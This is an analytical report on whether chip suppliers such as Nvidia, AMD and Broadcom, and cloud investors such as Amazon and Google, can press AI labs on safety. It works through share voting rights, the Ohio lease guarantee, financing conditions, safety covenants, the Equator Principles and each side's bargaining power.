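| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
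| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic created the trust to protect its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They currently include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it acts mainly through the directors it picks.

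Until the listing, outside investors who held voting preferred shares chose one of Anthropic's directors, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That seat is now one of the three that the founders can fill by themselves.

As a shareholder, Nvidia can't vote for directors or block decisions on which its shares carry no vote. It also can't put a resolution to the annual meeting, because the long-standing federal rule on shareholder proposals requires shares that can vote on them. Its Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares only when Nvidia sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so it can't convert them and keep them. AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft are in the same position.

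Nvidia does keep some rights under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated:

- Class N holders can vote as a group on a change to the company's charter that would make their own rights worse. But Amazon and Google own about 95 percent of the Class N shares held by suppliers, and Nvidia about 3 percent.
- Any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect certain company records. Since Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, it has covered mainly formal documents such as board minutes, and not the test results that engineers keep.
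- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Shareholders can sue if the directors fail to do so. In a listed company, they need to own only $2 million of shares, and Nvidia's $10 billion is 5,000 times that.

Of these rights, only the right to sue bears directly on safety, and it is hard to use. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A supplier that sued would also be taking one of its biggest customers to court.

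Selling the shares would be easier. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the suppliers had signed no lock-up on them, although unregistered shares generally can't be sold on the public market for the first six months. But Nvidia's stake is only 0.91 percent of Anthropic, and selling it would give the buyer votes that Nvidia never had.

Voting shares would not have given Nvidia much more power. If every Class N share carried a vote like a Class A share, Nvidia would have

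0.91% × 49.9% = 0.45%

of the general vote, and the founders would still win every time they agreed. Even people who own Class A shares can rarely change the result of a vote or the choice of directors, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The lack of votes matters more for Amazon and Google, which together own 28 percent of Anthropic. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. In either case the Class A holders would decide the general vote, and Amazon and Google would probably be the largest voters among them if their shares carried votes.

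Suppliers also seem to have no formal way to remove the trust. When Anthropic set it up, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a safeguard that a large majority of stockholders could use, with the required majority growing over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper arguing that investors could use such a majority to terminate the trust. Non-voting shares may never have counted towards that majority, since an earlier charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, excluded them from the supermajority votes it set out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so a supplier with a safety concern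 might not find experts there to hear it.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and CoreWeave

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and Microsoft owns 27 percent, but only the Foundation appoints directors, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). This power comes from a special share, and the Foundation would keep it even if it sold its whole financial stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), an opinion article by a critic of the arrangement. OpenAI also calls this share Class N, but unlike Anthropic's Class N, it gives its holder control of the board.

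Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has published the terms of Nvidia's shares, so outsiders don't know whether they carry votes, information rights or a veto. Even with votes, Nvidia could not choose directors while the Foundation has that power. Nvidia can still take its concerns to the board, but under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, directors may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, not its shareholders' financial interests. An investor's argument that an accident would hurt the share price should therefore not count as a reason for delay.

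Elon Musk holds supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, in SpaceX, xAI's parent. Weinberg and Pau described extra voting power as common among technology founders in an article in The Information about Anthropic's plans. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder needs only a little over one eleventh of the company for a majority of the votes. Nvidia's SpaceX shares presumably have one vote each, so it could vote against Musk but not outvote him. Nvidia hasn't disclosed whether it negotiated any other rights when it invested in xAI, or whether any such rights survived the merger with SpaceX.

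CoreWeave has a similar structure, in which the founders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. Nvidia bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, in January 2026, so it has a much smaller percentage of the votes than of the equity. Neither company announced a board seat for Nvidia with the purchase. Unlike at Anthropic, Nvidia can vote on directors and shareholder resolutions at CoreWeave, but to win a vote it would need the support of other investors and at least some of the founders.

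### Rights outside the shares

A supplier can negotiate a contract that gives it influence its shares don't. The best public evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission, which in January 2024 ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported the findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

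The staff found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights over their partner labs, to differing degrees. A lab must hear an investor with consultation rights before making a decision, but it can ignore the advice. Control rights let the investor limit or block a decision. Exclusivity rights restrict which other companies the lab can work with. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for most of the period. The cloud companies also had access to sensitive technical and business information that outsiders didn't, and the labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services.

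Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes at that time, so outsiders can infer little about a supplier's influence from a lack of votes. But the staff were studying competition, and worried that the partnerships would make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and for smaller rivals to get computing power and engineers. They did not examine whether an investor had used its rights to make a lab safer. The study also left out Nvidia.

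Anthropic's listing made more of these contracts public, including an investors' rights agreement and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. But Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that large parts of the commercial agreements were blacked out. Zinner points out that the contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw money. He adds that having these rights doesn't prove that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

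Investors can influence a company even without formal rights. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to keep the company to its mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had no vote on the board, but they helped to reverse its decision. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls "huge pressure from investors".

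### How often companies do what shareholders ask

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) measures how often private engagement works. It uses the internal records of a large institutional investor that asked American listed companies to change their environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. The records cover 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 companies, each sequence being all the letters, calls and meetings about one request. The investor achieved its aim in 18 percent of the sequences, and a success took about a year and a half on average.

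In the year after the first contact, shares of companies that agreed rose about 7 percent more than comparable shares, while shares of companies that refused did about as well as comparable ones. This suggests the changes didn't harm shareholders, but companies may have agreed mostly to requests that already suited them. Companies were more likely to agree if they cared about their reputation and had the resources to make the change. Environmental and social requests also succeeded more often when several investors made them together.

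An 18 percent success rate would be useful to a supplier that made many modest requests, since asking takes little effort, but it would be too low to rely on against one urgent danger. Labs also release new models much more often than every year and a half. But AI labs have money and care about their reputations, so they are more likely to agree to requests than many of the companies in the study.

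But the investor in the study usually held voting shares, and managers knew that a shareholder they ignored could later vote against them or persuade others to. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil while owning about 0.02 percent of its shares, because much larger shareholders voted for its candidates. Nvidia owns a far larger fraction of Anthropic but could not win seats this way, because its Anthropic shares carry no votes and the founders can outvote all other voting shareholders.

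Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, give a theoretical reason to care about votes. In their model, companies choose between a clean technology and a cheaper one that harms other people. Investors care somewhat about the harm, and can either sell their shares in the harmful companies (exit) or keep them and vote for the clean technology (voice).

Suppose a precaution would cost a company $100 million and spare the public $300 million of harm. An investor who owns one millionth of the company would lose $100 if it took the precaution. But the net benefit to everyone is $200 million, which is worth $20,000 to her if she values other people's gains at one ten-thousandth of her own, so she votes for the precaution. If most investors care about others at least this much and hold small stakes in many companies, the vote produces the best outcome for society.

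Exit works less well than voice in the model. When considerate investors sell, the share price falls, which gives the company some reason to change, but less considerate investors buy the cheaper shares and limit the fall. Exit can still do better than voice if most investors are selfish, because they would vote against the clean technology. In that case, neither approach generally reaches the best outcome.

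Nvidia is a poor match for the investor in this model, who votes for the precaution because she bears almost none of its cost. Nvidia owns 0.91 percent of Anthropic, so it would bear only about $0.9 million of the $100 million cost through its shares. But if the precaution also led Anthropic to buy $1 billion less of Nvidia's products, Nvidia could lose about $750 million of gross profit at its current margin. A supplier may therefore lose more than its shareholding suggests, unless chip orders hold steady or someone else buys the chips.

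Nvidia's executives also answer to its shareholders, who might not want them to give up sales for the public's sake. At Anthropic, Nvidia hardly has a choice between exit and voice, because it has no vote.

A lab's managers will talk to a supplier because the lab needs its products, which gives the supplier one advantage over the investor in *Active Ownership*. But they would talk to the supplier even if it owned no shares.

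### Whom non-voting shares protect

Non-voting shares can protect a lab's safety work from its suppliers. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic large amounts of computing capacity and would profit if it trained and ran larger models sooner. If their shares carried votes, they would have about 14 percent of the general vote and could use it to support directors who favoured growth over caution. The founders could outvote them, but only while most of the founders agreed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of very powerful AI, with trustees who have no money at stake. Giving suppliers votes would weaken that independence, because their main income from Anthropic depends on how much computing it buys.

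The same shares give a worried supplier no formal way to intervene. If Nvidia's engineers learned that Anthropic was neglecting security, Nvidia could warn its managers, directors and trustees, but it could not nominate a director, call for a shareholder vote or oppose the founders' choices. It might not even be free to sell, since the law restricts trading on confidential information. These limits would matter most if the founders became careless and the trust was slow to react.

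The protective effect is probably larger for now. A supplier cares much more about selling chips than about the safety of any one lab, so it would vote for expansion more often than for caution. But this depends on the founders and trustees being more careful than the suppliers, because non-voting shares also protect the founders' and trustees' mistakes.

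## Guarantees, funding milestones and loans as sources of pressure

AI labs need money for buildings and chips long before either earns anything, and a supplier that lends this money or guarantees a loan can set terms that it couldn't set as a shareholder. A shareholder normally pays once and then has only the rights that come with the shares. A lender or guarantor can insist on conditions before the lab gets any money, and the contract can let it demand early repayment, charge more interest or take over a building if the lab later breaks a promise.

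These powers apply only to promises in the contract. A lab that pays its rent on time gives a guarantor no grounds to act, however carelessly it handles its models. A financing contract therefore gives a supplier power over safety only to the extent that its conditions cover safety.

### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build and own the data centres, and an affiliate of OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it would also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

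SB Energy has to borrow to build the campus, and its lenders need to believe the rent will keep coming. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's promise to cover part of the loss if OpenAI defaults helps SB Energy secure that financing. The initial guarantees cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia's total liability under them is capped at $105 billion.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this kind of contract, a residual value guarantee, to the arrangement behind a car lease. The form of guarantee that Nvidia filed in August sets out what happens in Ohio:

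1. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or it misses payments under the lease and doesn't make them up in time. Nvidia may pay the arrears itself to keep the lease alive.
2. If SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it, it notifies Nvidia. Nvidia then has a fixed period to check the claim and must cover certain costs in the meantime.
3. Nvidia chooses what happens to the site. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it sell the property, let the lease end, or put off the choice for up to a year while it pays some of the costs.
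4. Unless Nvidia or its nominee takes over the lease, Nvidia pays SB Energy any shortfall.
5. Nvidia asks OpenAI for the money back.

Nvidia would owe a shortfall of roughly the guaranteed minimum value of the lease minus whatever SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale, according to a securities filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). Nvidia redacted the exact formula, but if one building's guaranteed value were $10 billion and the replacement lease were worth $7 billion, it would owe about $3 billion. The guarantee covers defined portions of lease and power payments, according to Nvidia's own report, so The Next Web's description of it as covering the buildings and not the rent is too narrow.

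SB Energy will build in nine phases, and Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. The amount Nvidia could owe on each phase should then fall over the 20-year lease. Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating, supplies a bank guarantee instead, or ends the lease as its terms permit.

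In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75 percent, one generation would earn Nvidia at least $112 billion, more than the most it could owe on the guarantees. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease and that another tenant could use the site if OpenAI left. A replacement tenant is plausible if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes, but much less so if it fails in a slump that leaves every lab with more computing capacity than it can use.

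### Why Nvidia needs OpenAI to grow

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth least if OpenAI ran out of money, which is when Nvidia would most need it. Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has become insolvent or stopped paying its bills, and by then other creditors would want their money too. If OpenAI could pay 20 cents for each dollar it owed, Nvidia would recover $600 million of a $3 billion payment. It might recover less, because it agreed that SB Energy's claims against OpenAI would come before its own. The promise would help mainly if OpenAI had the money but withheld the rent for some other reason, such as a dispute.

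OpenAI's income is Nvidia's main protection against losses on the guarantee. As its revenue grows, OpenAI becomes less likely to default, gets closer to the credit rating that would end the guarantee, and can buy more Nvidia equipment. A guarantor therefore has a reason to dislike anything that holds back sales for long, including a lab's decision to withhold a profitable model until it can make the model safe, though a delay of a few weeks would hardly matter over a 20-year lease.

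The guarantee also gives Nvidia some control. SB Energy and OpenAI need Nvidia's written consent to change the lease or the power contracts, so if OpenAI wanted a change, Nvidia could ask for a safety measure in return. After a default, Nvidia could hand the site to a tenant it trusted more, but it would not have that option against a reckless lab that kept paying its rent.

Nvidia can't threaten to withdraw the guarantee, because it gave the guarantee to SB Energy and can change it only with SB Energy's agreement. SB Energy has little reason to agree, since its own financing depends on the guarantee. Nvidia had far more power before it signed. According to the contract, SB Energy would grant the lease only if Nvidia provided the guarantee, so Nvidia could have demanded safety commitments from OpenAI as a condition of signing.

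Nvidia will have a similar opportunity if the campus expands, because it holds an option to support about 3.8 more gigawatts. At the same rate per gigawatt, this would mean another $94 billion of guarantees, and Nvidia could ask OpenAI to change its safety practices before agreeing to them. Axios reported in July that Nvidia was considering a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of chips. If that led to a loan, Nvidia could attach conditions to each instalment.

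None of the guarantee's published terms depend on how OpenAI tests, secures or releases its models. Nvidia redacted three of the nine events that end the guarantee, and neither the lease nor a related letter agreement is public, so a safety condition could exist in the unpublished text. Such a condition probably wouldn't release Nvidia from the guarantee, because companies may redact only terms that they consider immaterial, and investors would care about a clause that could cancel a $105 billion obligation.

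### Nscale and CoreWeave

Nvidia's guarantees for neoclouds are much smaller, and it may take payment in equity. It guaranteed up to $860.3 million of Nscale's lease obligations in exchange for warrants, and it can exercise further warrants if Nscale defaults. These further warrants would be poor compensation for a loss, because Nscale's shares would be worth least at that point. They are more useful as a deterrent, because exercising them would dilute Nscale's other shareholders.

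More shares might not give Nvidia any votes. 杨 (2026) reports in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* that warrants from an earlier funding round gave Nvidia more than 5 percent of Nscale in non-voting shares. Nvidia will be the only holder of these shares after Nscale's planned stock market listing.

Nscale's need for new money gives Nvidia more influence than the guarantee does. Nscale's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion on 30 September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). In September, Nscale arranged roughly $3 billion in convertible financing (loans that can turn into shares), of which Nvidia has committed $2 billion. Nvidia has no duty to give Nscale priority when it allocates chips.

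Nscale has also signed contracts worth up to $44.6 billion to supply Anthropic. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no one had committed the financing for them when Nscale filed its prospectus in September. If Nvidia were worried about a lab, it could refuse to invest more in the neocloud that planned to supply the lab, or ask the neocloud to write safety terms into the lab's contract. But this pressure would hurt Nscale first, even though it doesn't control the lab's conduct.

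In September 2025, Nvidia and CoreWeave agreed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must, until April 2032, buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. This partly insures CoreWeave against losing customers. It could make CoreWeave more willing to turn away a careless lab, provided that the contract counts the freed capacity as unsold. Nvidia would then have to pay for the idle machines, which gives it a reason to hope that CoreWeave doesn't restrict the lab.

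### What Anthropic's suppliers measure

Much of the financing that Anthropic's suppliers have agreed to provide comes in stages or replaces payments Anthropic would otherwise make in cash. Broadcom's $42 billion commitment is the largest in the exhibits to Anthropic's October prospectus, but Anthropic never receives it in cash. An Anthropic subsidiary rents chips from Broadcom, and Anthropic can cover each quarter's rent by issuing a note, a written promise to pay later.

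Rijo reports that these notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one.

Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity, and AMD's share purchases depend on the delivery and deployment of its chips. The table lists what each arrangement's known conditions measure.

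| Supplier and customer | Support | What the known conditions measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, for OpenAI's lease in Ohio | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | Finished buildings, missed payments, insolvency and credit rating |
| Nvidia, for Nscale's leases | Guarantee of up to $860.3 million | Default |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | Purchase of spare capacity | Capacity that CoreWeave can't sell |
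| AMD and Anthropic | Share purchases | Chips delivered and deployed |
| Google and Anthropic | Funding, including $30 billion that can depend on targets | Revenue |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Funding in stages | Computing capacity |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Notes of up to $42 billion | Rent due on chips, with higher interest in a breach period |

None of these known conditions concerns safety. But the public can't rule out a safety condition in the redacted parts of Anthropic's agreements, which include Google's revenue targets and the number of capacity units tied to Amazon's funding.

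A revenue target can discourage a lab from delaying a release for safety. Suppose a lab finds a dangerous flaw in a new model a month before a deadline for its next $5 billion of funding. If it delays the release by a month to fix the flaw, it loses that month's sales and may also miss the target, which would delay the $5 billion. How much this matters at Anthropic depends on how close Google's targets are to the revenue Anthropic already expects. Conditions based on chip deliveries put less pressure on release dates, since a lab can install chips on time and still hold back a model, but they reward the lab for expanding quickly.

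### What a safety covenant would need

A covenant is a condition in a financing contract that the borrower must meet or face stated consequences. Lenders commonly use covenants to limit a company's other debts or require it to hold a minimum amount of cash, both of which accountants can check. A safety covenant would need a duty that is almost as easy to check. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would not work, because the lab and the supplier could easily disagree about whether the lab had kept it.

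A better covenant might require the lab to give outside testers 30 days with each major new model before release. It might also require a yearly security audit of the lab's model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model. Both sides would know whether the lab had met these requirements. A lab that met them all could still cause an accident, because they cover what the lab does rather than how dangerous its models are.

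A chip supplier would need help to verify this. Nvidia may enter the Ohio campus to inspect equipment it owns there, but it would learn nothing about OpenAI's safety tests. An outside auditor would need access to the test results and permission to tell the supplier about a breach. Letting the supplier alone choose the auditor would be unwise, because a supplier that earns money from every expansion might prefer an auditor who rarely finds problems.

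The supplier must also have a remedy that it would use. Withholding funding is the obvious remedy, but it can hurt a guarantor as much as the lab. If Nvidia withheld promised funding from OpenAI, OpenAI might have to postpone buying equipment and lose the revenue that was supposed to pay its rent. If OpenAI then defaulted on the rent, Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantee, and its OpenAI shares would lose value. OpenAI's managers can foresee this, so they may not believe a threat to withhold funding. The telecoms manufacturer Lucent faced a similar choice in 2001 over its loans to a customer, Winstar.

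Broadcom's two interest rates suggest a more believable remedy. If a safety breach raised the rate on $5 billion of notes from 9 to 13 percent, the lab would owe about $200 million more a year but would keep receiving chips. Broadcom would profit from enforcing the rule as long as the lab could eventually pay. It would also profit from alleging breaches that had not happened, so the auditor would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. Setting the amount would be difficult, because a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing might simply accept a $200 million penalty.

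Withholding new support is a stronger remedy. For example, Nvidia could refuse to extend the Ohio guarantee until OpenAI corrected a breach. SB Energy's existing lenders would keep their protection, and OpenAI would have a reason to act quickly if it needed the extra capacity. But this would also delay Nvidia's own equipment sales, so Nvidia would have to care enough about the breach to accept the delay.

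### The Equator Principles

Banks have some experience with covenants about harm to outsiders. In 2003, ten of them adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social rules for financing large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. More than 100 financial institutions have since joined. The rules apply to project loans when the project costs at least $10 million. The bank first classifies each project by how much harm it could do.

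For the riskiest projects, the borrower must assess the likely harm, consult the people affected and plan how to limit the damage. Outside a list of rich countries, the project must meet standards from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. An independent consultant reviews the plans before the bank lends. The loan contract requires the borrower to follow the plans and report at least once a year, and an outside expert checks the reports. If the borrower breaks these covenants, the bank works with it to correct the problem. After a grace period, the bank may use any remedies it considers appropriate, but it doesn't have to.

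The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States shows how little this can achieve once construction is under way. Seventeen banks, most of which had adopted the Principles, lent $2.5 billion for it. In 2016, the Standing Rock Sioux objected that nobody had properly consulted them about the pipeline, which would cross the river just upstream of their reservation. The lenders commissioned a review from human rights lawyers, and ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their parts of the loan. The builders kept the loan, and oil was flowing by the middle of 2017. The protests did lead the banks to strengthen their rules on consulting Indigenous peoples for later projects, in a 2019 revision.

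The Principles may do more good before a bank lends, when the borrower still needs the money and can change its plans cheaply. This effect is hard to measure because banks report how many loans they completed in each risk category, but not which projects they rejected or what borrowers changed to get a loan. Banks can also leave easily, as JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo did in 2024.

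Chip suppliers could copy much of this system, including the independent review before any money moves, but they would have a harder time enforcing it than banks do. A bank that refuses to finance a pipeline loses the income from one loan and can lend the money to someone else. If Nvidia refused to support a campus like the one in Ohio, it could lose several generations of equipment sales, each worth more than the guarantee. The banks also agreed on common rules, which makes it harder for a borrower to find a more lenient member. A chipmaker that acted alone might send the lab to a competitor.

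The Equator Principles could apply to the Ohio campus if a member bank made a project loan to SB Energy. The bank would have to examine the campus's effects on the local environment and nearby residents, but not what OpenAI's models running there might do.

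## Whether the supplier or the lab has the stronger bargaining position

A lab will change its conduct to keep its chips only if it believes the supplier might withhold them. The threat to withhold chips works if the lab can't readily replace them and the supplier can afford to lose the business. A supplier that badly needs the lab's money probably won't carry out the threat.

In a dispute, the supplier benefits from a lab's high switching costs, which are the money, time and performance the lab would lose by moving its work to another company's chips. Big customers benefit from high customer concentration, which means that a large share of the supplier's revenue comes from its largest buyers.

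### How much Nvidia depends on a few buyers

Nvidia's revenue seems to have become less concentrated, but three customers still provided 44 percent of it in the six months to July 2026. Nvidia reported that one direct customer (a company that buys from Nvidia itself) accounted for 16 percent of revenue in the quarter to July 2026. A year earlier, two direct customers had accounted for 23 and 16 percent. Nvidia's *Segment Information* put the largest at 22 percent for the fiscal year to January 2026.

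These customers may not be the companies that use the chips. Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other firms. Many of these manufacturers are based in Taiwan, and Taiwan-based companies made up 28 percent of sales in the July quarter. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds servers for Microsoft, Nvidia counts the manufacturer as a direct customer and Microsoft as an indirect one. OpenAI could rent all of those servers from Microsoft and not appear in the figures.

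Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and enterprise, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year, while hyperscale sales grew by about 70 percent.

This split doesn't isolate the labs either. Hyperscalers rent GPUs to OpenAI and Anthropic, but also to thousands of other businesses, and they keep many for their own products. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprise grew in the July quarter, and Nvidia attributed part of that growth to hyperscalers renting from AI clouds. Microsoft could therefore rent GPUs from an AI cloud and pass the capacity on to a lab, and Nvidia would record the sale under AI clouds.

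A rough estimate is possible for OpenAI, which said that its computing capacity grew from about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang put Nvidia's sales per gigawatt at $20 billion to $25 billion for its older Hopper chips and about $30 billion for their successor, Blackwell. If all of OpenAI's extra 1.3 gigawatts was new Nvidia equipment at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, it brought Nvidia

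1.3 × 25 = $33 billion to 1.3 × 30 = $39 billion

or 15 to 18 percent of its revenue of nearly $216 billion for the fiscal year. The true share could be lower, because OpenAI also used chips that cloud companies already owned and rented some of Google's. It could also be higher, because cloud companies buy chips months before a lab can use them.

Anthropic probably matters less to Nvidia, since Anthropic does much of its computing on Google's and Amazon's chips. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia covered up to one gigawatt. At Huang's figure for Blackwell, a full gigawatt would bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 8 percent of its sales in the four quarters to October 2026. Anthropic will probably spread its purchases over more than a year.

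Losing one lab as a customer would probably hurt Nvidia less than losing H20 sales to China did, because other customers could use the same chips. The US government restricted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, but its quarterly revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $81.6 billion over the following year.

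Nvidia's ability to refuse a customer depends on continuing demand. Its commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. If all of this went into products with a 75 percent gross margin, Nvidia would need about $1.56 trillion of sales to use it up, more than three years' worth at the October quarter's rate. While chips are scarce, these commitments give Nvidia more to sell to other waiting customers. If demand weakened, Nvidia would have to find buyers for parts it had already promised to pay for, and it would find it hard to turn away a customer as large as OpenAI.

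### Where the labs could go instead

All three labs use Nvidia GPUs, but their alternatives differ greatly. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with help from Broadcom. No lab publishes how long it would need to move its work, so the last column is a rough estimate.

| Lab | Main sources besides Nvidia | Time needed to move work, if other chips were available |
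| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD GPUs on order | Days or weeks for running finished models, months for training |
| OpenAI | AMD GPUs, custom chips designed with Broadcom, Trainium | Months for running many of its models, perhaps a year for its largest training runs |
| xAI | None known on a comparable scale | Probably a year or more |

Developers usually write a model in a general software framework that works with several kinds of chip. But the calculations the model repeats most often need tuned routines, called kernels, and kernels written in Nvidia's CUDA software don't run on TPU or Trainium chips. To move a model to those chips, engineers have to rewrite the kernels, check that the model's answers are still as good, and work out again how to divide the job among thousands of chips. Training is harder to move than running a finished model, because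 a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work in step.

Anthropic has already done much of this work, since it runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. But using several kinds of chip causes problems. In August 2025, an error in the setup of its TPU servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A separate fault in Google's software for TPUs sometimes made Claude produce the wrong words, and Anthropic's engineers took weeks to track it down.

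OpenAI is at an earlier stage of adopting alternatives to Nvidia. It has long maintained Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on both Nvidia and AMD chips, so AMD should be its easiest alternative. But AMD and Broadcom did not plan to start supplying OpenAI until the second half of 2026. xAI built its Memphis data centres around Nvidia GPUs and has the least experience with other chips. Installing replacements would not delay it for long, since it set up its first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days.

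Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips rather than the chips themselves. If he is right, a rival can't win customers just by making an equally fast chip. His argument probably fits xAI well and OpenAI fairly well. It fits Anthropic less well, because Google and Amazon have built their own systems and software that are good enough for Anthropic to train leading models on.

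A shortage of chips limits the labs more than software does. AMD, Google and Amazon depend on TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, so a lab that lost its Nvidia supply would need replacements from the same factories. Nvidia has reserved much of its supply years ahead. Kerravala reported that Kress told analysts Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

A refusal to sell also affects only a lab's future chips, since the ones in its data centres keep working. Suppose a lab plans to triple its computing capacity in a year, as OpenAI did in 2025, and Nvidia withholds all new chips for six months. At a constant growth rate, the lab would have expected to reach 1.73 times its starting capacity by then. It would have 58 percent of that planned capacity if Nvidia was its only source, and 79 percent if half of its new chips were coming from other companies. The lab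 could stay in business in either case, but it would fall much further behind its competitors if it relied on Nvidia alone.

Nvidia would need help to impose even this delay on OpenAI or Anthropic, because both rent most of their Nvidia capacity from cloud companies. If Nvidia stopped selling to one neocloud, either lab could rent from Microsoft or Oracle instead. Nvidia would have to persuade all the cloud companies not to rent new machines to the lab, and some of them have invested in the lab themselves.

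Google and Amazon have much more leverage over Anthropic than Nvidia does, because they make many of the chips it uses and run the data centres that house them. But their stakes in the company are also much larger than Nvidia's, so they would lose far more by carrying out a threat that damaged it.

### OpenAI's right to buy AMD shares

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, about a tenth of the shares outstanding at the time.

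OpenAI receives the right to buy these shares in stages. The first stage depends on the first gigawatt, and later ones follow as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. AMD's share price, which was about $165 just before the announcement, must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last stage. OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones too.

The warrant works like a discount whose size depends on AMD's success. If OpenAI bought all six gigawatts and AMD's shares reached $600, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI stopped after one gigawatt, it would keep the shares it had earned but lose its chance at the rest. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying from AMD and to help AMD's chips succeed with other customers.

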